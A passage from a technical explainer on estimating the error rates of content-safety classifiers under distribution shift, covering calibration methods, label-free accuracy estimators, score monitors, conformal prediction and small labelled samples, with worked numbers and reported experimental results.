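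LaSCal, the full method, then chooses the temperature that makes this estimated error smallest. Popordanoska and colleagues tested it on Amazon reviews, with four language models that predicted the number of stars, and on three sets of photographs. They created label shift by sampling, so that every class was equally common in the target data but not in the source data. The figures below are squared calibration errors, multiplied by 100 and added up over the classes, so they aren't comparable with ECE:

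| Correction | Amazon reviews | Wild animals | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.19 | 19.36 | 10.62 | 70.47 |
| Source temperature | 6.10 | 17.33 | 4.88 | 28.54 |
| TransCal | 10.25 | 14.67 | 6.53 | 56.37 |
| Expectation maximisation after a source correction | 3.05 | 19.31 | 4.39 | 26.43 |
| LaSCal | 3.38 | 14.71 | 4.63 | 5.87 |

On the reviews, LaSCal nearly halved the error that remained after fitting a temperature on the source data, though expectation maximisation did slightly better. The gain looks smaller when measured by ECE. For one of the four models, ECE was 19.1% without correction, 3.5% with the source temperature and 2.8% with LaSCal.

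LaSCal's large advantage on CIFAR-100 may be less useful than it looks. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that its temperatures there were much higher than those of related methods, and they suspect a problem with the optimisation. A very high temperature gives all 100 classes a score near 1%. Since each class makes up exactly 1% of the balanced target data, these scores would be almost perfectly calibrated class by class but would give no information about any particular photograph.

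A temperature is also a poor correction for a two-class classifier when harm is rare. In the earlier example from the balanced test set, flagged items score 0.976 and passed items 0.169. If the estimator exactly estimates the true harmful shares in the traffic, 0.288 and 0.002, the temperature that minimises the squared error is about 0.26. This correctly lowers the passed items' score to 0.002, but it raises the flagged items' score to almost 1, although only 28.8% of them are harmful. The estimator doesn't require a temperature, and Popordanoska and colleagues say it can be combined with any correction applied after training. For rare harm, a developer could use the estimator to choose a constant to add to the logit gap.

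Popordanoska and colleagues also tested the estimator on tissue images, using a classifier that detects tumours. One in six source images showed a tumour, and the share in the target data ranged from one in six to four in five. The estimates stayed close to the true calibration error throughout, though they varied more as the shift grew. They were least accurate with 1,000 images, when they tended to be too high. The researchers give 4,000 as an example of a sufficient number.

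Safety teams more often face the opposite shift, from a balanced test set to rare harm. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023), tested this with balanced source photographs and target data in which the most common class was up to 100 times as frequent as the rarest. It found the estimates reliable there too. In another of its experiments, the estimates improved when the researchers calculated the weights from the true class proportions, so better estimates of prevalence would help.

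Moreo compared LaSCal with other methods on ten tabular datasets, drawing test samples in which the share of positive items varied at random between 0 and 100%. LaSCal was clearly the best of four dedicated calibration methods. Expectation maximisation had lower calibration error than LaSCal on nine of the ten datasets when the classifier was logistic regression, whose scores are usually fairly well calibrated, but LaSCal had the lower error on nine when the classifier was naive Bayes, which is known for poor calibration. Guard models are often overconfident, so an operator should correct a guard model's scores on source data before using expectation maximisation.

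### Reweighting source items under covariate shift

*Importance weighting*, which assumes covariate shift, multiplies each labelled source item by

weight = frequency of such texts in the traffic / frequency of such texts in the source data

and calculates the error rates from the weighted items. Consider the coded phrase for selling drugs again. Suppose the source data are 100,000 labelled posts from an earlier month. Of the 1,000 harmful ones, ten contain the phrase, and the classifier missed all ten but caught 800 of the other 990. In the new traffic, 250 posts in 100,000 contain the phrase and 750 are harmful posts of the other kinds. Each of the ten source posts gets a weight of 25, and each of the 990 gets a weight of 0.76. The weighted recall is 61%, compared with 80% on the unweighted source data.

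The estimate is right, but ten posts carry a quarter of the weight. If the classifier had caught two of them, the estimate would have been 66%. If the source data had contained no posts with the phrase, the operator would have had nothing to reweight, and the calculation would have used only the other kinds of harm, giving a recall of 81% when the true figure was 61%. Importance weighting can therefore correct for a known kind of harm that has become more common, but it can't supply labels for a new one.

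In practice, nobody counts texts one by one. An operator can train a second classifier to distinguish source items from traffic, which needs no labels for harm. If this second classifier gives an item a probability h of coming from the traffic, and there are n_s source items and n_t traffic items, then

weight = (n_s / n_t) × h / (1 − h)

With equal numbers of source and deployment items, an h of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. This weighting is difficult with text because a live conversation may differ from a benchmark prompt in length, formatting, or references to recent events. If the second classifier recognised nearly every source item from such features, h would be close to zero for almost all of them. A few unusual items would then receive most of the total weight and largely determine the estimate.

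### PAPE

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use the same weights to recalibrate the scores before estimating any error rates. Their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), has three steps:

1. Train a second classifier to distinguish source items from traffic, and calculate a weight for each source item.
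2. Fit a function that turns the original score into the probability of harm, using the labelled source items with those weights.
3. Apply the function to the traffic and add up the corrected scores.

In the running example, the corrected scores are 0.288 for flagged items and 0.002 for passed items. Adding them up gives an estimated 800 harmful items among those flagged and 200 among those passed, so the estimated recall is 80%. PAPE uses the corrected scores only for estimation and doesn't change the classifier's verdicts.

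Białek and colleagues prove that the error in PAPE's estimate of accuracy is no larger than the calibration error of the corrected scores on the traffic. The guarantee doesn't extend to F1, and it wouldn't help much with recall when harm is rare. Suppose the corrected score of passed items is 0.002 but the true share of harmful items among them is 0.012. The calibration error is just under one percentage point, so the estimated accuracy is at most one point off. But the estimated number of misses is 200 when the true number is about 1,170, and estimated recall is 80% when true recall is 41%.

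The researchers, three of whom work for NannyML, a vendor of monitoring software, tested PAPE on US census data. They trained classifiers on data from 2015, used 2016 as the labelled source, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Over 36,557 batches, the average errors were as follows, in units of the natural sampling variation of each measure in a batch of that size:

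| Estimate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Recalibrated scores without weights | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

If performance had never changed, assuming no change would still have given an error of about 0.8 from sampling variation, so PAPE came fairly close to the best possible result. Recalibrating the scores on 2016 data produced most of the improvement over assuming no change, and the weights added a little more.

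Census records contain far fewer variables than text does, and Białek and colleagues say PAPE works best on data with few dimensions. They also say it fails under concept shift. For example, CaseLaw's policy revision changed only the labels, so every weight would be 1 and the estimated accuracy would not change.

For text, Moreo tested several calibration methods on film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. He trained language models to recognise positive reviews on one site, then tested them on samples with a growing share of reviews from another. Overall, none of the four dedicated calibration methods did better than *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic curve to the source labels and ignores the traffic. But three of the four, including TransCal and another method designed for covariate shift, did better than Platt scaling when the model was trained on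 business reviews and tested on film reviews, a larger change of subject. Half the reviews in each dataset were positive, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods behave when the class of interest is rare.

### Average thresholded confidence

The estimator of Garg and colleagues, *average thresholded confidence*, needs no weights. It assumes that the number of low-confidence items rises and falls with the number of errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 50 of 1,000 labelled source items. The operator finds the confidence threshold that exactly 50 of those items fall below, say 0.80. If 120 of 1,000 traffic items fall below 0.80, the estimated error rate is 12% and the estimated accuracy is 88%.

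The method sets the cut so that the number of source items below it matches the number the classifier got wrong, here 50, but they need not be the same items. The estimate can therefore still be good when the classifier is overconfident. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the estimate, because it preserves the order of the items' confidence and the cut moves with the scores.

Garg and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple model where a classifier relies on one dependable feature and one misleading one. In moderation, the misleading feature might be swearing, which often accompanies abuse but doesn't prove it. When harmless posts contain more swearing, the two features conflict more often. In the model, the number of errors then rises in proportion to the number of low-confidence items. That proportion can change if the distribution of the dependable feature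 changes. When the clearest examples of that feature disappear from the traffic, the method overestimates accuracy.

Garg and colleagues also compared estimators on real datasets, including CivilComments, which contains article comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Where temperature scaling could affect the result, they first fitted the temperature on source data.

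| Estimator | CivilComments | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 11.03 | 2.38 |
| Source accuracy, adjusted by the change in average confidence | 10.99 | 2.28 |
| Importance weighting by confidence | 10.80 | 2.29 |
| Disagreement between two separately trained models | 16.65 | 17.87 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 7.14 | 1.62 |

Average thresholded confidence did best on both datasets, but its estimate was over seven points off on toxicity. Garg and colleagues say in their summary that its error was 5.8 points or less on the WILDS datasets, which include CivilComments, but this doesn't match their table. A similar classifier was wrong on about 10% of the comments in the WILDS 2.0 experiments described earlier, so an error of seven points is nearly as large as the error rate a safety team would want to estimate. On photographs from subgroups absent from training, the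 method's error ranged from about 7 to 20 points. It also did badly on F1 in Białek and colleagues' census experiment, where its error was 2.97, compared with 2.53 for assuming no change.

This estimator cannot detect confident misses. The 250 missed posts with the coded phrase, each scored 0.02, would all count towards the estimated accuracy.

Sharpening can also raise the estimate without correcting any errors. Suppose 90 of the 120 traffic items below the cut have a confidence between 0.67 and 0.80. One round of sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 lifts all 90 above 0.80, so only 30 items remain below the cut and the estimated accuracy rises from 88% to 97%. If the source scores were sharpened by the same formula, the operator could correct the estimate by moving the cut to 0.94. But a classifier trained on sharpened pseudo-labels from the traffic would probably become more confident on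 the traffic than on the source data, and a new cut fitted to source items would not fully correct for that.

### Estimators that train on the traffic

Some estimators use pseudo-labels to measure the classifier without changing it. *Reverse testing* trains a second model on the traffic, using the original classifier's verdicts as labels, then tests the second model on labelled source data. If the original verdicts were mostly wrong, the second model should learn the wrong rule and do badly on the source data.

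In the census experiment, Białek and colleagues adjusted the reverse testing result with a regression fitted on source data. Its average error for accuracy was still 2.31, worse than the 1.62 from assuming no change. For F1, its error was 2.06, compared with 2.53 from assuming no change. The researchers considered the errors of reverse testing too large for it to be useful on any measure they tested.

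Reverse testing would also fail to detect new kinds of harm. If the original classifier missed 250 harmful posts containing a coded phrase, a second model trained on its labels would learn to treat the phrase as harmless. If no source item contained the phrase, this mistake wouldn't affect the second model's test result, and the original classifier would seem as reliable as before.

*Self-training ensembles*, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2021, compare the classifier with a group of other models. Moreo explains that the method uses their rate of agreement as its estimate of accuracy and updates the group over several rounds. To expose an error, the ensemble needs some independent knowledge of the correct labels, because models that make the same mistake as the classifier will agree with it. Garg and colleagues' results illustrate this risk. The rate of disagreement between two models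 was a poor guide to their error rate on both text datasets. The models had learned from the same labelled data and differed only in their random initialisation and training order.

### Three forms of one problem

Moreo proves that, for two classes, a perfect solution to any one of calibration, prevalence estimation and accuracy estimation would solve the other two. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, their average is the prevalence. The number of correct verdicts is then the sum of the scores of the flagged items, plus the sum of 1 minus the score for each passed item. In the running example, that is 800 plus 97,020 correct verdicts, or 97.8% of the traffic.

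A perfect estimator of accuracy would reveal the prevalence if the operator applied it to flagged and passed items separately:

prevalence = accuracy on flagged items × share flagged + (1 − accuracy on passed items) × share passed

With an accuracy of 28.8% on flagged items and 99.8% on passed ones, the two terms are 0.8% and 0.2%, which add up to 1%. A perfect estimator of prevalence could also calibrate a classifier by estimating the prevalence among items with a score of 0.90, then 0.80, and so on.

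This conversion doesn't always work with real estimators. Among flagged items alone, recall and the false-positive rate are both 100%, so the label-shift formula gives zero divided by zero. An operator would need information beyond the verdict, such as differences between the scores within the group. Moreo built practical versions of the conversions by working with ranges of scores. He concluded that they did not perform as well as the dedicated calibration methods under label shift. On the review texts, however, three converted methods had the lowest average ranks for calibration error, two of them adapted from prevalence estimators and one from an accuracy estimator. Moreo also mentions Wu and Resnick's *Calibrate-Extrapolate* framework for the social sciences, which already combines calibration with prevalence estimation.

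Operators can also use the equivalence to check an estimate of accuracy. An estimate of 95% accuracy on the 97,220 passed items implies about 4,860 misses and a prevalence of at least 4.9%. An operator who has good reason to believe that only about 1% of the traffic is harmful should reject that estimate. When harm is rare, estimates of accuracy need to be very precise. An error of seven percentage points in the accuracy on passed items, similar to the average error of the best estimator on CivilComments, would change the implied number of misses by about 6,800, when the true number is 200.

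## Detecting change in live traffic

An operator who trusts none of these assumptions could settle for an alarm that goes off when the traffic changes. What the alarm means depends on whether the monitor detects changes in the texts or their scores, detects a fall in accuracy, or estimates the size of that fall. Monitors can detect changes in texts or scores quickly and without labels. Detecting or measuring a fall in accuracy still requires labels from the traffic or an assumption about those labels, because scores and accuracy can each change without the other.

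### Changed scores and lost accuracy

Suppose the classifier in the 100,000-item example flags every item that scores above 0.15. A war film comes out, and 30,000 harmless posts about it replace 30,000 harmless posts on other subjects. The new posts score 0.10, while the old ones scored 0.002. Both scores are below the threshold, so the classifier makes as many errors as before.

In another month, an expression used in 4,000 posts takes on a harmful meaning, as in the earlier comparison of two cases with the same traffic. The scores don't change, but the classifier now misses most of the harmful posts.

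| | Before | War film | New harmful meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 2,780 | 2,780 | 2,780 |
| Share of items whose score has changed | | 30% | 0% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% | 95.8% |

A monitor that compares scores would raise an alarm over the film but not over the expression. The film harms calibration, since the scores now imply about 3,900 harmful items when there are 1,000, but it doesn't make any verdict worse.

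### Monitoring the scores

The usual score monitor is based on the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*. It compares the classifier's latest scores with a reference set of scores from a period when the operator believes nothing was wrong:

D = largest value, over all s, of |share of latest scores ≤ s − share of reference scores ≤ s|

If 97 of 100 reference scores are at most 0.1 but only 60 of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.37. The statistic responds to any change in the distribution of scores, upwards or downwards.

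In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this monitor on two small classifiers (DeBERTa and Text-Moderation) and two guard models (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma). The monitor recalculates D with each new item, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. To allow for this, Leong ran it on 50 streams with no shift, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

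Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a different kind. There were five kinds: harmful prompts reworded by GPT-4o, harmful prompts in Singlish (a Singaporean form of English), harmful passages inside long texts, published jailbreak prompts, and prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. With 20 random seeds and windows of 100 or 200 scores, this made 800 runs. The table shows the average delay, in items, between the start of the shift and the alarm:

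| Classifier | Reworded | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The monitor raised an alarm in every run. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift had started and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream with no shift. Of the runs, 694 (86.8%) met both conditions, and the other 106 were false alarms. The mean delay was 39.7 items with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

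The size of the window explains much of the delay. In one test on DeBERTa, the alarm threshold was 0.292. With a window of 100 scores, each new item can change D by at most 0.01, so about 30 shifted items must arrive before the alarm, or somewhat fewer if chance differences have already raised D.

These shifts were far larger than most a platform would see. The streams went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, whereas a rise in prevalence from 1% to 5% under label shift could change D by at most 0.04. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the monitor raised an alarm in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of the content was shifted. A *cumulative-sum* monitor, which adds up small excesses over the expected score until they cross a threshold, reached the same detection rate with 4% shifted content, but took about 930 items to do so.

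Some alarms did not concern harmful content. Leong's software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long examples. The monitor still raised alarms on these streams after 25 to 47 items on average. Leong says the benchmark measures whether a monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy.

False alarms depend on how varied the reference traffic is. On streams with no shift, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, but those streams resembled the ones used to set the thresholds. When Leong ran DeBERTa on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, its rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on this mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The mixture left out prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which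 removed 62% of the creative writing, so it was probably less extreme than real traffic. The cumulative-sum monitor raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run of this experiment and hardly more than before in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which replaces old scores with newer ones. This would prevent some false alarms as harmless topics come and go, but harmful content could also enter the reference if it spread slowly enough.

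A monitor can compare the classifier's internal representations of the texts instead of its scores. In Leong's tests, one such monitor raised an alarm in all 120 runs as soon as it had a full window of shifted texts, with false alarms on 0% to 10% of clean windows. It might detect a burst of posts containing a new code word even if they all scored 0.02. It might also react to the war film, so somebody would have to read the posts to tell which had happened.

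### Conformal prediction after an alarm

After an alarm, an operator might want the classifier to mark the items on which its verdict is no longer dependable. *Conformal prediction* is a method for building the prediction sets described earlier. The basic version has three steps:

1. For each item in a labelled calibration set, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
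2. Find the cut-off q that about 90% of these values don't exceed. With 300 items, q is the 271st smallest value.
3. For a new item, calculate the same value for each possible label, and include the label if its value is at most q.

If q is 0.70, an item scored 0.90 gets only the label "harmful", because the value is 0.10 for "harmful" and 0.90 for the other label. An item scored 0.60 gets both labels. If new items come from the same distribution as the calibration items, at least 90% of the sets will contain the true label, even if the scores are badly calibrated. That guarantee no longer holds after a shift.

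Under covariate shift, importance weighting can in theory restore it by giving more weight in step 2 to calibration items that resemble the new traffic. Leong's system tries this after an alarm. It trains a logistic regression to distinguish calibration items from new ones by their internal representations, converts its output into weights, and limits every weight to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, the weighting had almost no effect. The table shows the share of sets that contained the true label when the new items were reworded prompts:

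| Classifier | Before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The failure comes from having too many dimensions and too few texts. Each representation has 768 numbers for the small classifiers and up to 4,096 for the guards, while the calibration set held only 300 items. The logistic regression could therefore separate the calibration items from the new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration item a probability near zero of belonging to the new traffic, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1, which had the same effect as not weighting the items at all.

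A test with no shift supports this explanation. Leong split harmless texts at random into two groups and trained the same kind of regression to tell the groups apart using Text-Moderation's representations. The regression classified 94% of its training texts correctly but did no better than chance on other texts. An operator could easily miss this failure because the effective sample size, a common check on weights, is highest when all the weights are equal, and here it was 300 out of 300.

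Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. However, Leong didn't measure how many sets contained both labels, and a rule that always returns both has perfect coverage. The calibration items were also all harmless, while the new items all counted as harmful, so reweighting the calibration set can't provide information about how the classifier scores harmful text.

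### Testing whether accuracy has fallen

The *suitability filter* of Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, addresses accuracy directly. It tests whether accuracy on unlabelled data is lower than on a labelled test set by more than a margin m, which the operator chooses in advance. The procedure is as follows:

1. On labelled source data, train a small model to predict whether each of the classifier's verdicts is right. Its inputs are 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as the highest probability, the entropy and the largest logit.
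2. Apply this model to the test set and to the unlabelled traffic, and average its predictions on each. The two averages are estimates of accuracy.
3. Run a one-sided statistical test of whether the estimate for the traffic is within m of the estimate for the test set. If the test is passed, report "suitable". Otherwise report "inconclusive".

Suppose the estimates are 95% on the test set and 94% on the traffic, the individual predictions have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the margin is two percentage points. With 2,000 items in each set, the test statistic is

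(0.94 + 0.02 − 0.95) / √(0.10²/2,000 + 0.10²/2,000) = 3.2

This is above the usual cut-off of about 1.64, so the classifier counts as suitable. With 200 items in each set, the statistic is 1.0 and the result is inconclusive. A score monitor with too little data raises no alarm, which an operator may take as good news. The suitability filter instead requires evidence that the classifier is suitable, which seems right for a safety classifier.

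The guarantee depends on the correctness estimates. If they are too high by δ_source on the test set and by δ_target on the traffic, the operator has to replace the margin with

m′ = m + δ_source − δ_target

If the estimates are exact on the test set but three points too high on the traffic, a two-point margin becomes −1, so the traffic would need a higher estimated accuracy than the test set to pass. Measuring the error on the traffic, δ_target, requires labels from that traffic. Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample periodically. They state that without a bound on these errors, there is no guaranteed limit on how often the filter wrongly reports "suitable".

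The experiments used an uncorrected margin of zero, so any fall in accuracy counted. On satellite photographs from later years or other regions, the filter was right 91.9% of the time and passed 1.8% of the datasets it should have rejected. In nearly 29,000 experiments with satellite photographs, it never labelled a dataset "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than three points.

The filter also did well on the CivilComments toxicity data, where it made the right decision 93.3% of the time and passed 0.2% of unsuitable datasets. But this test used only comments from the same distribution as the source data. The filter could therefore distinguish samples on which the classifier happened to do better or worse, but the test did not show whether it could detect a new kind of abuse.

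Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and average accuracy, and say that it doesn't address label shift or applications where each individual error matters. When harmful items are rare, recall can fall sharply with little change in average accuracy. If the classifier in the 100,000-item example stopped catching harmful items, its recall would fall from 80% to zero, but its accuracy only from 97.8% to 97.0%. A filter with perfect estimates and a margin of one percentage point would therefore correctly return "suitable".

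### Regime-Conditional Verification

A safety classifier's scores may contain little information about its misses. Sandoval and Topcu therefore estimate errors from the classifier's internal state, the few thousand numbers it computes just before its verdict. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification, trains two logistic regressions, called probes, on those numbers. One estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts.

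They separate the verdicts because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing harm and an "unsafe" one only by blocking something harmless, so the two can have different error rates at the same probe score. Suppose that at some score, "safe" verdicts are right 90% of the time and "unsafe" ones 60%, and that 80% of the items with that score have "safe" verdicts. A single calibration would assign both kinds of verdict 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%, which is 24 points too high for the "unsafe" ones. In the experiments, using two probes instead of one improved agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons. Nearly all of that gain came from training the probes separately rather than calibrating them separately.

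On held-out items from the same datasets, the probes had an ECE of 1.1% to 1.4%. A verdict that passes an item is wrong if the item is harmful, so the probes' error probabilities for passed items also serve as well-calibrated harm scores on data like their training data. The method also reverses any verdict that is probably wrong, which caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items the classifiers had passed, depending on the classifier and dataset.

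A comparison with probes that read only the classifier's confidence score shows how much the scores leave out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts and replies, the share of missed harmful items that each kind of probe caught was:

| Classifier | Probe on internal state | Probe on score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 70% | 22% |
| WildGuard | 38% | 6% |
| Beaver | 81% | 70% |

Many misses had confident "safe" scores, so a monitor or estimator that uses only scores would treat them as reliable. The better probes need access to the classifier's internals, which a company that rents its classifier through an API usually doesn't have.

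The method counts the items whose verdicts have less than a 95% estimated chance of being right, and separately those with less than a 50% chance. It raises an alarm when either count stays above its normal rate for long enough. This needs no new labels. Sandoval and Topcu tested it with Llama Guard 3 on ten categories of harm left out of the probes' training. Each run started with 2,000 ordinary items, then the share of items from one of these categories rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000.

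The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median injected share of 11.5%. About 420 injected items would have arrived by that point. The median share for individual categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a harm that never exceeds 1% of traffic.

The 90 runs on clean traffic also produced 14 false alarms. The design allowed for false alarms in up to 30% of runs of 19,000 items, and ChatGPT receives 19,000 messages in less than a second. An operator of that size would have to monitor a sample or set much stricter thresholds, which would delay the alarms.

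A Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on the ordinary scores did about as well. It also detected all 100 campaigns, though slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. Reading the internal state therefore helped much more with correcting verdicts than with detecting campaigns. A monitor adapted from average thresholded confidence raised a false alarm on all 90 clean runs because the share of low-confidence items had drifted from 6.1% to 7.3%.

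### Repairing the probes

An alarm from these probes doesn't give the new error rate. If the probes are calibrated on the current traffic, the average of their estimates is the error rate, for the same reason that calibrated harm scores add up to the number of harmful items. But a shift large enough to cause an alarm may also have spoiled that calibration. Sandoval and Topcu accept this and assume that the probes stay calibrated between retrainings.

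Retraining requires labelled data. After each alarm, they labelled 300 items from the new mixture, updated the probes, and tested them on another 300 labelled items. An update passed if recall and the share of harmless items blocked were each no more than five points worse than before the drift. If it failed, they labelled 300 more, up to four times. An update passed within this limit in 79 of 100 drift episodes, and the median number of labels used was 600.

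The accepted updates passed that test partly because little recall had been lost in the first place. Of the 79 updates, 44 had higher recall than the old probes, 27 had the same and 8 had lower, with a median gain of 1.4 points. Each recall figure had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the permitted loss.

A language model, GPT-5-Nano, produced the labels by applying a written policy. The classifiers' agreement with these labels rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, but their agreement with human labels fell in two. The larger fall was from 98.7% to 95.7%, for WildGuard on WildGuardMix. WildGuard had been trained on much of that dataset, which probably raised the 98.7% figure.

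In five longer tests, Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in succession and added each one to the reference traffic after a successful repair. Two of these tests ended when a new campaign caused no alarm. By then, earlier campaigns made up 54% of the reference traffic in one test and 43% in the other. Labelling starts only after an alarm, so nobody could confirm whether the undetected campaigns had done any damage.

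### When the model changes and the traffic doesn't

Scores can also drift when user behaviour stays the same. Some safety classifiers are probes on the chatbot's internal state, so a new version of the chatbot changes their scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measures the effect on error rates. The researchers trained each probe on one version of a public language model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran the same prompts through the next version without changing the probe or the threshold.

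In the worst case, replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with the chat version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, replacing one chat version of Mistral 7B with another cut recall from 73.8% to 36.5%. In both cases, the probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before, with AUROC (the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one) changing by less than 0.006. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but many harmless prompts cross the threshold.

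In the first half of the study, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. Most of those updates turned a base model into a chat model, which few operators would do to a model that a working classifier relies on. In the second half, which covered updates between chat versions and between successive stages of chat training, the rate at least doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two halves, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference in results.

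An operator can check for this problem with stored prompts known to be harmless. The operator calculates the mean and standard deviation of these prompts' raw scores on each version of the model, then estimates the share above the threshold by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. If the mean is −5, the standard deviation 1.5 and the threshold −1.5, the estimate is about 1%. If the update moves the mean to −4 and the standard deviation to 2, the estimate rises to 10.6%.

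They compared several checks on 156 combinations of an update and a layer of the model, counting a case as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by half or more:

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
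| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to any change in the scores, including changes far from the threshold, so it raised an alarm on nearly half of the harmless updates. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the bell-curve estimate.

Choosing a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine comparisons. This method needs no new labels, but it relies on the old ones and assumes that harmless traffic still resembles the stored prompts. It also doesn't guarantee that recall will return to its old level. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, recall fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% with the new threshold.

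An operator who has no stored prompts could choose the threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before the update. This works only if prevalence stays the same. A classifier with a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 1.4% of traffic when 1% of it is harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the operator keeps the flag rate at 1.4%, recall can't exceed 28%. In a simulation of this rise on Aegis 2.0 prompts, recall fell from around 40% before the update to between 20% and 23%.

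## Adding a small labelled sample

With even a few hundred labelled traffic items, an operator no longer needs to assume how the traffic relates to the source data. Labels on a random sample of flagged items measure precision and show whether high scores are calibrated. Estimating recall takes far more labels because misses are rare. Better sampling and statistical corrections reduce that number, but they help little with harmful items that the classifier confidently passes.

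### Labelling flagged items and passed items

Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 300 of the 2,780 flagged items in the running example and find that 86 are harmful. The estimated precision is 28.7%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 34%.

The operator can use the same labels to measure calibration. If 100 of the 300 items have scores near 0.90 and only 30 of those are harmful, the scores are about 60 percentage points too high. The 95% interval for the true harmful share is 21% to 40%, so the classifier is clearly overconfident on these items. The operator can then replace 0.90 with 0.30 without assuming anything about prevalence or the kind of shift.

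To estimate recall, reviewers must also look for misses among the 97,220 passed items. A random sample of 1,000 contains two misses on average, and about one such sample in eight contains none. If reviewers find two, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.02% to 0.72%, which is about 24 to 700 misses among all the passed items. With 800 known catches, recall could then be anywhere from 53% to 97%. If reviewers labelled 10,000 passed items and found 21 misses, the range would narrow to between 72% and 86%.

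Reviewers' mistakes matter more on unflagged items than on flagged ones. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.2% of harmless unflagged items as harmful, they would add about two false misses per 1,000 and double the estimate.

### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more misses by checking the items the classifier labelled with the least confidence. *Stratified sampling* divides the items into bands by score, takes a random sample from each band, and weights each sampled item by the number of items it represents. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling as a cheaper way for platforms to report recall.

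Suppose the classifier flags everything above 0.15, and reviewers label 1,000 passed items from three bands:

| Score | Items | Labelled | Found harmful | Items represented by each label | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08–0.15 | 2,000 | 400 | 28 | 5 | 140 |
| 0.03–0.08 | 10,000 | 400 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Below 0.03 | 85,220 | 200 | 0 | 426 | 0 |

The estimate is 190 misses, close to the true 200, and the estimated recall is 81%. The reviewers found 30 misses, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would have contained about two.

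The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people assign the labels and the classifier only affects which items they label. But the lowest band can make the estimate very imprecise. The usual formula for the confidence interval calculates each band's uncertainty from the share of harmful items found in its sample. The 200 items sampled from the lowest band included no harmful ones, so the formula gives that band zero uncertainty and produces an interval for recall of 74% to 88%. But finding none in 200 is compatible with a harmful share of up to 1.8%, which would mean about 1,560 more misses and a recall of 31%.

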